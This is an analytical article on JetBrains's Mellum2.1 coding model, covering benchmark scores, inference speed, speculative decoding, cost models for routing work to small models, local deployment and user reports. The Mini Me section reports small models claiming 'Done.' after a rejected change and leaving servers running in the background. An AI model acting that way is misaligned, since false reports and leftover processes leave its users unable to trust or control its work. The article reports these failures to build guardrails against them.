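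The benchmark also remains useful for small models because the newer ones are too hard for them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, an open-weight model with 276 billion parameters (12 billion active), scored 3.2 percent on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and 0.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both versions of Mellum would probably score close to zero on such tests, so the scores would not show the improvement between them.

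### Stronger models and harder tests

Several open-weight models with about 3 billion active parameters do well on SWE-bench Verified. Ornith (2026) reports 79.0 percent for its Ornith-1.5-35B, and Raschka lists 73.4 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 67.6 percent for North Mini Code. To match North Mini Code, Mellum2.1 Instruct would have to solve 338 of the 500 issues, which would mean that Mellum2 Instruct had already solved half as many, or 169. That is hard to reconcile with JetBrains's complaint that Mellum2 couldn't work well enough inside a repository, so Mellum2.1 Instruct probably scores well below all three models. The two 35-billion-parameter models, though, need about three times as much memory for their weights as Mellum2.1 Instruct does at the same precision.

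Competition has also increased among models of Mellum2.1's size. In August 2026, Ornith released a dense model with 9 billion parameters that it says clearly outperforms Qwen3.6-35B, a stronger model than the Qwen3.5-9B in JetBrains's comparison. In early December, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, first among open-weight models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token, a class that includes Mellum2.1. MiniCPM5 has 15 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and scored 11 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations. It is a reasoning model, so it is more comparable to Mellum2.1 Thinking than to the Instruct model.

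The Index also shows that SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of a model's wider abilities. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scores 76.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified in Ornith's table but only 6 on the Index, well below MiniCPM5.

Developers of large coding models now report harder tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) includes these results from late November:

| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Terminal-Bench 4.1 (%) |
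|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 47.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| SWE-2.1 | Cognition | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 | Moonshot | 19.9 | 59.7 |

Even the best of these models fails more than half of FrontierCode 2.0, so the test can still distinguish between them. The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. Kimi K3.1 scores close to the leaders on the command-line benchmark but less than half as high as they do on FrontierCode.

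Training as well as size accounts for the gap between these models and weaker ones. Cognition built SWE-2 Flash by further training Inkling-Small, without changing the number of parameters, and the score rose from 3.2 to 24.0 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 and from 0.9 to 20.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. JetBrains relied on the same principle when it kept the Mellum2 network and changed only the later training. But a network with 2.5 billion active parameters may reach its limit much sooner than one with 12 billion, and a doubling of scores from one version to the next doesn't show where that limit is.

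SWE-Atlas QA may be the most relevant of the newer tests for Mellum2.1's intended jobs. It requires a model to answer questions about a codebase rather than repair it. The models in Cognition's comparison score between 61.3 and 77.4 percent, and their order changes again, with GPT-6.2 Sol, one of the strongest on FrontierCode, in last place. A developer who wants a sub-agent to explain unfamiliar code would learn more from a result on this test than from a one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

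## How fast the model generates text

People measure a language model's speed in three ways. The first is the number of tokens per second that a single request gets, which a programmer notices when waiting for an answer. The second is throughput, the number of tokens per second that a server produces in total, which matters more to a company with one server for hundreds of programmers. The third is the time an agent takes to finish a task, such as fixing a bug, which is usually what matters most to the person who assigned it. That time also depends on how many tokens the model writes and how long the tests take.

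### The June tests on one H100

Kojic and colleagues measured Mellum2's speed on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, using vLLM. They rounded the weights to FP8, a format that takes one byte per number. They based the request sizes on real code completion traffic, which averages 2,304 input and 256 output tokens per request.

When the server handled one request at a time, Mellum2 generated 192 tokens per second and Qwen2.5-7B generated 193, so either model took about 1.3 seconds to write 256 tokens. In the throughput test, which kept the server fully occupied with back-to-back requests, Mellum2 generated 5,179 tokens per second. That was 21 percent more than Qwen2.5-7B and 79 percent more than Qwen3-8B, another dense Alibaba model. It works out to 20.2 requests per second for Mellum2, 16.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3 for Qwen3-8B.

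At the June launch, JetBrains advertised "more than 2x faster inference" than similar-sized models. The technical report compares the model's speed with that of two others, and it is less than twice as fast as either. JetBrains may have meant dense models with 12 billion parameters or more, which would be slower than those two, but the report's speed test doesn't include any. Someone replacing Qwen2.5-7B could expect a busy server to handle about a fifth more requests, but a lone user would notice no difference.

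### Mellum2.1 against Qwen3.5-9B

Mellum2.1 has the same network, so it runs at the same speed as Mellum2 unless the multi-token prediction head is switched on. The published comparisons with Qwen3.5-9B are:

| | October announcement (Thinking) | November release (Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | JetBrains | AlternativeTo |
| Hardware | One H200 | Not given |
| Speed on a single request, relative to Qwen3.5-9B | Not given | About 1.4 times |
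| Throughput under heavy load, relative to Qwen3.5-9B | Almost 2 times | Up to 1.8 times |
| Gain from the multi-token prediction head | About 1.6 times on a single request | Up to 1.8 times |

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. AlternativeTo doesn't give the request length or the number format for the November figures either, so nobody could repeat the test from its report.

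It also isn't clear whether the factor of 1.4 was measured with the prediction head on. If it was, and the head speeds up generation by a factor of 1.6, Mellum2.1 without the head would be slightly slower than Qwen3.5-9B. If it wasn't, turning the head on could raise the lead to a factor of about 2.2, provided that Qwen3.5-9B has no similar speedup. AlternativeTo attributes the lead to the small number of active parameters, which suggests that the head was off. The June result also suggests this, since Mellum2 without the head kept up with Qwen2.5-7B, which is smaller than Qwen3.5-9B.

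Mellum2.1's lead may also be smaller on longer requests, because the attention design of Qwen3.5-9B is better suited to long texts than to short ones. An agent that has read a dozen files, for example, sends far more than 2,304 tokens.

### Why the speed gain is smaller than the saving in parameters

Mellum2.1 generates text only 1.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5-9B on a single request, although Qwen3.5-9B uses 3.6 times as many parameters per token (9 billion against 2.5 billion).

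To generate each token, the processor has to fetch the weights it needs from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) ran a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. The card processed a prompt of 4,100 tokens at 1,540 tokens per second but generated only about 44 per second. Processing the prompt was faster because each fetch of the weights serves many tokens at once, whereas generation needs a new fetch for every token.

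Mellum2 takes much longer to generate a token than it would take just to fetch the weights. At one byte per weight, it fetches about 2.5 GB per token. The fastest 80 GB version of the H100 can deliver 3,350 GB per second, so the fetch takes at least 0.75 milliseconds. At 192 tokens per second, each token takes 5.2 milliseconds. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters and needs at least 2.3 milliseconds to fetch them, but it also takes 5.2 milliseconds per token.

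The rest of the time is spent on work that doesn't shrink when fewer parameters are active. Both models have 28 layers, which must run one after another. Within a layer, the processor must start and finish a series of small operations, and Mellum2 has extra ones for the router and the experts. On these figures, Mellum2 would generate only about 225 tokens per second even if fetching the weights took no time.

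The earlier experiment with fewer experts also suggests that experts add more latency than the time it takes to fetch them. Using 2 experts instead of 8 would save only about 0.3 milliseconds of fetching per token, but JetBrains found that it cut latency by a factor of about 1.5.

With many users, the processor handles one token from each request in the same pass. A dense model fetches its weights once for the whole group. Mellum2.1 has to fetch every expert that any of the tokens needs, and different tokens need different experts. If the routers choose evenly and independently, *n* tokens together use this share of the experts in each layer:

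1 − (7/8)ⁿ

The next table applies the formula to Mellum2.1's published dimensions. The last two columns divide the weights fetched by the number of tokens written.

| Requests handled together | Experts used per layer | Weights fetched (billions) | Per token, Mellum2.1 (billions) | Per token, Qwen3.5-9B (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 26 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 56 | 10.8 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
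| 64 | 64 | 12.1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Mellum2.1 fetches more weights than Qwen3.5-9B when it handles about ten or more requests at once. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because similar code tends to go to the same experts, so real requests overlap more than this estimate assumes.

Mellum2.1 is still faster under load because it does less arithmetic. Each token passes through only eight experts per layer, however many the processor has loaded for the whole batch. Arithmetic also takes up a larger share of the time on a busy server, partly because the server has to process input as well as generate text. In the June test, Mellum2 processed about 46,500 input tokens per second while generating 5,179.

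But a graphics processor does arithmetic most efficiently in large batches, and a mixture of experts splits the work into small ones. With 64 requests, a dense layer multiplies each of its matrices by 64 vectors at once, while each of Mellum2.1's experts gets eight vectors on average. Judging by the June request rates, the same H100 did about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second with Qwen2.5-7B as with Mellum2. The server also has to read every request's stored keys and values, and having fewer active parameters doesn't reduce that work.

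### Speculative decoding with the prediction head

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass through the network. A small, fast component predicts the next tokens, and the main network checks them during its normal pass. In Mellum2.1, the multi-token prediction head makes these predictions.

Suppose the model has written `for i in range(` and needs to continue.

1. The main network makes a normal pass and picks `len`.
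2. The head combines the vector that the main network has just computed with the new token, `len`, and guesses that `(` comes next. vLLM (2026) describes this step in an article on speculative decoding with AMD graphics processors.
3. In the next pass, the main network processes `len` and `(` together. It scores the candidates to follow `len` and, in case the guess is right, the candidates to follow `(`.
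4. If the main network also picks `(` after `len`, the program keeps the guess and adds the next token, perhaps `items`. This pass has produced two tokens.
5. If the main network picks something else, the program throws the guess away and uses the main network's choice. The pass has produced one token, as it would have without the head.

At temperature 0, the model generates the same text with the head as without it, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. At higher temperatures, the program needs a rule for accepting guesses that preserves the main network's probabilities. Usually, it divides the main network's probability for the guessed token by the head's probability for that token. It then accepts the guess with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.

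Suppose only `items` and `users` could come next. The main network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the head gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The head guesses `items` 80 percent of the time, and the program accepts three quarters of those guesses, so it writes `items` 60 percent of the time. When it rejects `items`, which happens 20 percent of the time, it writes `users` instead. It also accepts every guess of `users`, which adds another 20 percent. The final shares of 60 and 40 percent match the main network's probabilities, so a poor head can slow the model down without making its answers worse.

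If the program accepts a share *a* of the guesses, each pass yields 1 + *a* tokens on average. If guessing and checking took no time, a 1.6-times speedup would require an acceptance rate of 0.6, and a 1.8-times speedup would require 0.8. They do take time, so the real rates must be higher. If each pass takes 10 percent longer, the required rates rise to 0.76 and 0.98. "Up to 1.8 times" is therefore probably a best case, such as code that repeats a pattern the model has just written, and 1.6 is a safer figure for planning.

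This calculation assumes one guess per pass, because JetBrains designed the head to make only one. Red Hat (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a single head so that a server can apply it several times in a row to get more guesses. With two guesses, a pass yields up to three tokens, and a gain of 1.8 would need an acceptance rate of only about 0.53, before counting the extra computation.

#### Where the head helps less

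On Hugging Face, one user asked whether the technique helps mixture-of-experts models much, since most reported gains came from large dense ones. The doubt is reasonable because a dense network checks a guessed token with weights it has already fetched, while Mellum2.1 may need different experts for that token. A pass with two tokens therefore uses about 15 experts per layer instead of 8 and fetches roughly 50 percent more weights.

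On an H100, loading those extra weights takes about 0.4 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 5.2 milliseconds that a pass takes anyway. A laptop with 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth would need about 37 milliseconds to fetch the weights, instead of 24. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, its speedup would fall from 1.8 times to about 1.2 times, though it would be somewhat larger if neighbouring tokens shared experts. People who run the model on their own machines should therefore measure the speedup before relying on it.

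A busy server also benefits less, because it already uses each fetch for many tokens and every rejected guess uses computation that could serve other users. JetBrains's figure of 1.6 is for a single request.

#### Why the June models came without it

The first Mellum2 downloads didn't include the head, although the technical report described it. After a user pointed this out, JetBrains confirmed that the weights were missing and said it planned to add them, perhaps with the next minor release. It also said the head would probably need "healing" after reinforcement learning. JetBrains had trained the head with the rest of the network during supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then changed what the main network writes, so the head's guesses presumably matched it less often. Both Mellum2.1 models include the head.

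### What the head did during training

JetBrains built the head mainly to improve pre-training, because a network that has to prepare for the token after next may learn more about how a piece of code will continue. Speed was a secondary reason. During training, an error by the head counts a tenth as much as an error in predicting the next token.

To test the idea, Kojic and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens, once with the head and once without. Training took 7 percent longer with the head. They removed it before testing, so the scores measure how training with the head affected the main network.

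| Benchmark | Without the head | With the head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 31.1 | +10.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 18.3 | 26.2 | +7.9 |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 41.1 | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.1 | 22.3 | +3.3 |
| GSM8K | 30.6 | 33.6 | +3.0 |
| MBPP | 36.8 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, second scoring method | 38.7 | 38.3 | −0.4 |
| MBPP+ | 56.6 | 56.1 | −0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.3 | 40.1 | −1.2 |
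| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 59.5 | 58.0 | −1.5 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 10.4-point gain amounts to 17 more solved problems, with a standard error of about 4.8 points. HumanEval+ uses the same problems, so it adds little independent evidence. The head made no difference on MBPP, which also consists of short Python programs.

The 3.6-point gain on MMLU disappears under the second scoring method, which seems to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The head may have helped the model learn the multiple-choice format sooner rather than learn more facts. Next-token prediction error was also nearly the same in both runs. With one run of each kind, the experiment gives JetBrains a fair reason to include an addition that takes little compute, but it doesn't establish that the head makes a model better at programming.

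### How long a whole task takes

Mellum2.1 Instruct generates text at the same speed as Mellum2.1 Thinking. On agentic coding tasks, it writes about half as many tokens, according to AlternativeTo, so it takes about half as long to generate them.

That difference is small, given that the Instruct model writes no reasoning trace. On one set of repository issues, Laguna S 2.1 wrote more than four times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. Mellum2.1 Thinking either reasons more briefly or writes long tool calls and edits, which the Instruct model must also write.

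The whole task doesn't get twice as fast, because the agent also reads files and runs commands. Take an invented repair in which the Thinking model writes 20,000 tokens:

| | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, at 192 tokens per second | 104 s | 52 s |
| Reading input | 15 s | 15 s |
| Running tests and other commands | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 179 s | 127 s |

The Instruct model finishes 29 percent sooner. If the prediction head speeds up both models by a factor of 1.6, the other model takes 140 seconds in total and the Instruct model takes 108, so it finishes only 23 percent sooner.

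Zed, which makes a code editor, measured a similar effect when it shortened the output of its edit-prediction model. The average number of tokens fell by 67 percent, from about 270 to 90, but the median response time fell by only 28 percent, from 189 to 136 milliseconds. Zed also needed 30 percent fewer servers for the same traffic, so shorter answers can save money even when users hardly notice the speedup.

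Reading can take longer than in the invented example, depending on how the agent program handles earlier text. Suppose each of 25 steps adds 1,000 tokens of file contents and test output. If the server keeps its stored keys and values between steps, it reads 25,000 tokens in total, which takes 16 seconds at the reading speed in Bartlett's test. If it has to start again at each step, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 25,000. That adds up to 325,000 tokens, which takes three and a half minutes at the same speed.

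Failed attempts also take time. If a user repeats an attempt until the tests pass, the average time per repair is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. The Thinking model takes 179 seconds per attempt and the Instruct model 127, so the Thinking model would have to succeed more than 1.4 times as often to be quicker overall. It is unlikely to do so on small fixes, where the Instruct model does nearly as well, but it might on hard ones. Reasoning multiplied Laguna's success rate on the difficult DeepSWE tasks by 2.4, though it may also have made each attempt much longer.

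Qwen3.5-9B solves more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified than Mellum2.1 Instruct, which generates text 1.4 times as fast. Mellum2.1 Instruct loses its lead in writing time if Qwen3.5-9B needs 29 percent fewer tokens for the same task. Token counts also aren't quite comparable across models, because each model family divides text differently. Mellum2.1 has a vocabulary of 98,304 tokens, chosen with code in mind, while Qwen2.5-7B has about 152,000 and may need fewer tokens for the same file. A team choosing a model for an agent would do better to time the candidates on a few dozen of its own tasks, including the ones they fail.

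## Use in coding agents and on private hardware

JetBrains expects developers to run Mellum2.1 Instruct alongside a larger model, on their own machines, or both. Its reasoning, given in the June announcement *Mellum2 Goes Open Source*, is that as AI products grow more complex, delay and cost hold them back more than a lack of ability does.

### The case for a focal model

An agent calls its model many times, and most calls have to wait for the previous one to finish. An extra two seconds on each of 40 consecutive calls adds 80 seconds to the user's wait. JetBrains argues that many of these steps are repetitive and limited enough for a small, fast model, and that large models should keep the hard ones. It aims to make the whole system faster, cheaper and easier to control, not to replace every model in it.

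JetBrains suggests several uses for Mellum2. As a router, it reads each request and picks the model or tool to handle it. It might send "rename this variable" to a small model and "find out why orders vanish under heavy load" to a large one. In a documentation search, it could condense ten pages of results to half a page before a large model reads them. As a sub-agent, it could gather the files needed for a code fix, convert data between formats, plan, or check another model's work.

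Planning and validation are the least convincing of the listed uses. A validator must catch errors, but Mellum2 Instruct detected only 18 percent of false premises in JetBrains's tests. JetBrains recommended the Thinking model for multi-step planning.

Researchers at Nvidia made a broader version of the argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025). An agent asks its model for a narrow range of things, often in a fixed format, so much of a large model's general ability goes unused. The researchers put the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for a model with 70 to 175 billion. For three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls. They judged this from the kinds of calls each agent makes, without swapping the models and measuring the results.

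*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tests a system that sends each question to a cheap model first, then to a more expensive one only if a small trained scorer gives the answer a low rating. On a set of news headlines, the system matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 98 percent lower cost. That result may not carry over to coding agents, because classifying a headline takes one call and has one right answer, whereas a wrong edit early in an agent's run can spoil every later step.

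### When trying the small model first saves money

Suppose an agent gives each job to the small model, checks the result, and hands the job to a large model if the check fails. The small model's attempt costs *s*, the check costs *v* and the large model's attempt costs *L*. If the small model succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a job is

*s* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Sending every job straight to the large model costs *L*. Trying the small model first is therefore cheaper if

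*s* + *v* < *pL*

W&B, which hosts open models, lists Mellum2 Instruct at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens in its *JetBrains Mellum2 12B A2.5B inference overview*. Mellum2.1 Instruct has the same network, so it should cost a provider about the same per token to run. Prices of large models vary widely. For comparison, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

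In a small repair, the model might read 100,000 tokens, including rereads, and write 5,000. This costs $0.0055 with Mellum2 Instruct and $0.375 with the large model, 68 times as much. The success rate the small model needs then depends almost entirely on the check.

| Who or what checks | Cost of one check | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The project's existing tests | Almost nothing | 1.5% |
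| The large model, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 500 | $0.0375 | 11.5% |
| A programmer, for two minutes at $60 an hour | $2.00 | 84% |

The last row assumes that the programmer reviews the result whichever model produced it. A failed attempt by the small model then requires a second review, so the condition becomes *s* + *v* < *p*(*L* + *v*). The 37-cent difference in computing costs is small compared with two dollars' worth of a programmer's attention. For a team whose programmers read every patch, a small model therefore makes sense only for jobs it nearly always gets right, or when automatic checks run before a person sees the result.

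#### Failures that nobody notices

So far the check has caught every failure. Real tests miss some, and a missed failure costs more than a repeated attempt because somebody has to find and repair it later. If the check misses a share *m* of the failures and each of these costs *D*, the average cost is

*s* + *v* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*mD*

The next table assumes that the small model succeeds 60 percent of the time and that the large model does the checking. A cleanup takes a programmer either five minutes or an hour. Without the small model, every job costs $0.375.

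| Failures the check misses | Average cost, $5 cleanup | Average cost, $60 cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| 2% | $0.23 | $0.67 |
| 10% | $0.38 | $2.58 |
| 25% | $0.66 | $6.16 |

The small model halves the cost if checks catch every failure, but the saving disappears if they miss one in ten, even when each cleanup takes only five minutes. Spending more on checking can therefore reduce the total cost. With the $5 cleanup, a free test suite that misses 10 percent of failures gives an average cost of $0.34. Checking with the large model costs nearly four cents but lowers the average to $0.23 if it misses only 2 percent.

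These figures somewhat favor the large model because they leave out its failures. If it leaves an unnoticed error that costs $5 in 2 percent of its jobs, its average cost rises to $0.475. Trying the small model first, with a check that misses 10 percent of failures, is then cheaper again, at about $0.41. A team has to compare the unnoticed errors of both arrangements, which it can do only by reviewing finished jobs.

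Large models also keep getting cheaper. At a tenth of the reference price, the repair costs $0.0375, and the small model still needs only a 25 percent success rate if the large one checks its work. But the saving per job shrinks from 18 cents to about one cent, while a programmer's time to fix a mistake costs the same as before. One unnoticed $5 error in every 25 jobs is enough to cancel the saving at the reference price, compared with one in 375 at a tenth of that price.

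#### Keeping long output away from the large model

Using a sub-agent to condense test output can also save a lot of money. If a test run prints 20,000 tokens and the large model makes 15 more calls with that text in its context, it processes 320,000 tokens in total, for $0.96. A provider that charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated text would reduce this to $0.15. Mellum2 Instruct processes the output once for a tenth of a cent and returns a few lines to the large model.

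On cost alone, the most attractive use of a small model is as a sub-agent that summarizes results for a large one, but its summaries are hard to check. If three tests fail and the sub-agent reports only two, the large model may fix those two and stop. An agent program can reduce this risk by counting the failed tests itself and asking the small model only what the error messages mean.

#### Hosted or self-hosted

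Belcak and colleagues also discuss the objection that large providers can serve any model cheaply because they keep their hardware busy. The same objection applies to running a small model on a company's own server. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that $3 would also buy about 545 of the repairs above at W&B's prices. A team that runs fewer than 545 such jobs an hour pays more per job on its own server than for the hosted model, unless it already has the hardware for other reasons. Most small teams that self-host would do so for confidentiality or offline work and accept the extra cost.

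### Fitting 12 billion weights into memory

All 12 billion weights, not only the active ones, have to stay in memory, and they take up 24.3 GB at 16 bits each. vLLM's guide gives about 29 GB for Mellum2 Instruct, probably because that figure includes working memory. A single H100, H200 or A100 data-centre processor has more than enough memory, but a home graphics card with 24 GB does not have enough.

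Compressed GGUF files use fewer bits per weight. In *Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct-GGUF*, CodeFault published a set for the June model and measured each file's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. At a value of 14, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The last column below adds the 1.9 GB that keys and values need at the full context length of 131,072 tokens.

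| Format | Weights (GB) | Perplexity | With a full context (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 24.3 | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Q8_0 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Q6_K | 10.9 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 9.2 | 14.6 | 11.1 |
| Q4_K_M | 8.1 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Q4_K_S | 7.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Q4_0 | 6.9 | 180.5 | 8.8 |

CodeFault advises against Q4_0, and the figures strongly support this, but they are less useful for choosing among the other files. Three smaller files score better than Q6_K, and several compressed files score better than the uncompressed weights, which makes no sense as a ranking of quality. The measurements are precise to about 0.2, so chance in the choice of text doesn't explain these results. Encyclopedia articles are a poor test for a model that JetBrains trained to answer programmers. Running each file on a few dozen coding tasks would be a better test.

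The files are also larger than their names suggest. Q4_K_M comes to 5.3 bits per weight rather than 4. The "K" formats pack weights in blocks of 256, and one matrix in each expert has rows of 896 weights, which don't divide evenly into those blocks. The conversion program probably falls back on a larger format for these matrices, which fits the file sizes.

A 12 GB graphics card can hold the Q4_K_M file and a full context if the serving program discards old keys and values in the sliding-window layers. Otherwise the context needs 7.5 GB, and the two don't fit together. Q8_0 just fits on a 16 GB card. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run Q4_K_M, but the editor, the browser and the project's tests have to share the remaining memory.

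The experts make up 91 percent of the weights. On computers with little graphics memory, llama.cpp, the open-source program behind many local AI tools, can keep them in ordinary memory while the graphics card holds the rest. In the Q4_K_M file, the experts for one token amount to about 0.9 GB, which takes roughly 12 milliseconds to fetch from ordinary memory at 80 GB per second. A dense model with 9 billion parameters at the same compression would need about 75 milliseconds for its weights, so the small number of active parameters is a real advantage on such a machine. Leaving the experts on a solid-state drive works badly because fetching them at 5 GB per second takes nearly a fifth of a second per token, unless many are already in memory.

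Someone whose computer has more memory may prefer a bigger model. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, recommends Alibaba's dense 27-billion-parameter model for programming on a MacBook or an Nvidia RTX card. Its weights take up about 17 GB at five bits each. He prefers it to the faster 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts from the same family because it is more powerful, although it made his laptop very hot. A programmer who waits for one answer at a time may well accept the slower speed and the heat, but an agent that makes hundreds of small calls benefits more from speed.

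### Serving software

Programs that support Mellum2 should also load Mellum2.1, though the prediction head may need separate support. When Mellum2 came out, vLLM could run it only in nightly development builds, and support was planned for a stable release after version 0.22.0. Using the model in an agent also requires turning on tool calling and selecting the "hermes" parser, which converts the model's text into tool calls. Without these settings, the agent may receive a request to open a file as ordinary text and do nothing.

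Support in llama.cpp began with build b9482 in June. The project had reached b12648 by 24 November, according to The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build*, so any recent copy is new enough. A newer build may also be faster. In the same tests, which used another model, b12648 read a 512-token prompt at 1,751 tokens per second, twice as fast as b12004, although five of the six workloads showed no clear difference. Hugging Face's Transformers library can also load GGUF files and gained efficient support for them in September, according to Sun's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026).

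JetBrains published its own GGUF files in June, in five formats for each variant. The download counts in JetBrains' *Mellum2 GGUF* add up to about 32,000 for the Instruct files and 4,800 for the Thinking files. Automated systems can inflate such counts, but a gap this wide is consistent with the company's account that people running models on their own machines wanted a terser one.

### What the developer of Mini Me found

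The most detailed user reports come from k33g, who develops the agent program Mini Me. k33g explained in *Mini Me release v0.3.0* (2026) that agents such as Claude Code can run local models but, unlike Mini Me, weren't designed for those models' limits in memory, computing power and context length.

The first test, on 19 October, used Mellum2 Instruct in the Q4_K_M format. In *Learning Rust gently with Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct and Mini Me (Part 1)*, k33g (2026) set it up as a tutor and left only two tools on, one for fetching web content and one for saving answers. The tutor explained how to write a first Rust program and how to add a `Human` structure with a name and an age. When k33g asked how to change the values of `person`, it misread the question and gave code that creates a new person from a name and an age entered by the user. When k33g asked about "an existing person", it correctly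 said to declare the variable as mutable. The other explanations worked when k33g followed them.

Two days later k33g switched to the model's larger Q8_0 file and allowed it to run commands and edit files. k33g asked it to look up how to start a project with Ratatui, a Rust library for text interfaces, and then to create one. The model found the documentation and wrote a lesson, but it created no files. When k33g then asked it to follow its own instructions, it built a working project. Claude had written the documentation, so a large model had prepared the material for the small one, much as JetBrains proposes. A person noticed the missing files at once, but a large model that had delegated the job might have read the lesson and proceeded as if the project existed.

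Such silent failures became the main subject of the November releases. In *Mini Me v2.0.0*, k33g (2026) lists several from work with three small models, including "Mellum2 12B", with no variant named. A model wrote a file to the wrong directory, reported "Done." after Mini Me had rejected its change, or left a server running in the background. k33g first caught these problems with separate scripts, then built guardrails into Mini Me. Such guardrails lower the share of unnoticed failures in the cost calculation.

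k33g (2026), in *Mini Me v2.2.0*, adds a cheaper kind of check. A "decision model" with 3 billion parameters, LiquidAI's d1-3B, writes no text. It answers prepared questions with a probability, and Mini Me can use it to check tool calls or to spot instructions planted in a file. It needs memory of its own, though, and a model that small will miss things too.

k33g's *Mini Me v2.2.1 & v2.2.2* (5 December 2026) draws on sessions with Mellum2, Mellum2.1 and two other models. With a context window of about 16,000 tokens, longer tasks never finished. One session ended after three and a half hours, during which the model kept rereading the same files. When the window fills up, the agent program shortens the earlier text. If that removes a file's contents, the model opens the file again and the window refills. Mini Me now shortens the text further each time, keeps an outline of the code, and stops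 a model that keeps rereading the same files. A longer window is another remedy for Mellum, because its keys and values take up little memory.

Other faults came from the tools. A program that checks Go code sometimes reported "clean" while it was still reloading the project, and small models accepted that result. The models also used up to a quarter of their calls to update a plan, so Mini Me now prompts them to update it once per finished task. k33g doesn't say which model had which problem.

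After these changes, Mellum2.1 Thinking passed the test script on the first try, in 18 calls. This was a single run, in a program that had been adjusted to small models over several weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Mellum2.1 Instruct by that date, and Mini Me's repairs suggest that Instruct's results will depend heavily on the agent program around it.

### Mellum in JetBrains's own products

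JetBrains used the first Mellum for code completion in its AI Assistant. Its public material on agents shows other companies' models. The JetBrains Air page has a menu of four agents. Claude Agent runs on Anthropic's Fable 5, Codex on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and Gemini CLI on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Junie, JetBrains's own coding agent, also appears with Gemini 3 Flash.

A menu like this lists only the main model, so JetBrains could still use Mellum for routing or summaries inside Junie. Junie would be a natural place to test this, since JetBrains controls both the agent and the model and could measure how many calls Mellum takes over and how many of its mistakes go uncaught. JetBrains has instead asked outside developers of coding agents and self-hosted tools to try Mellum2.1, and AlternativeTo reports that their feedback will help shape the next version.
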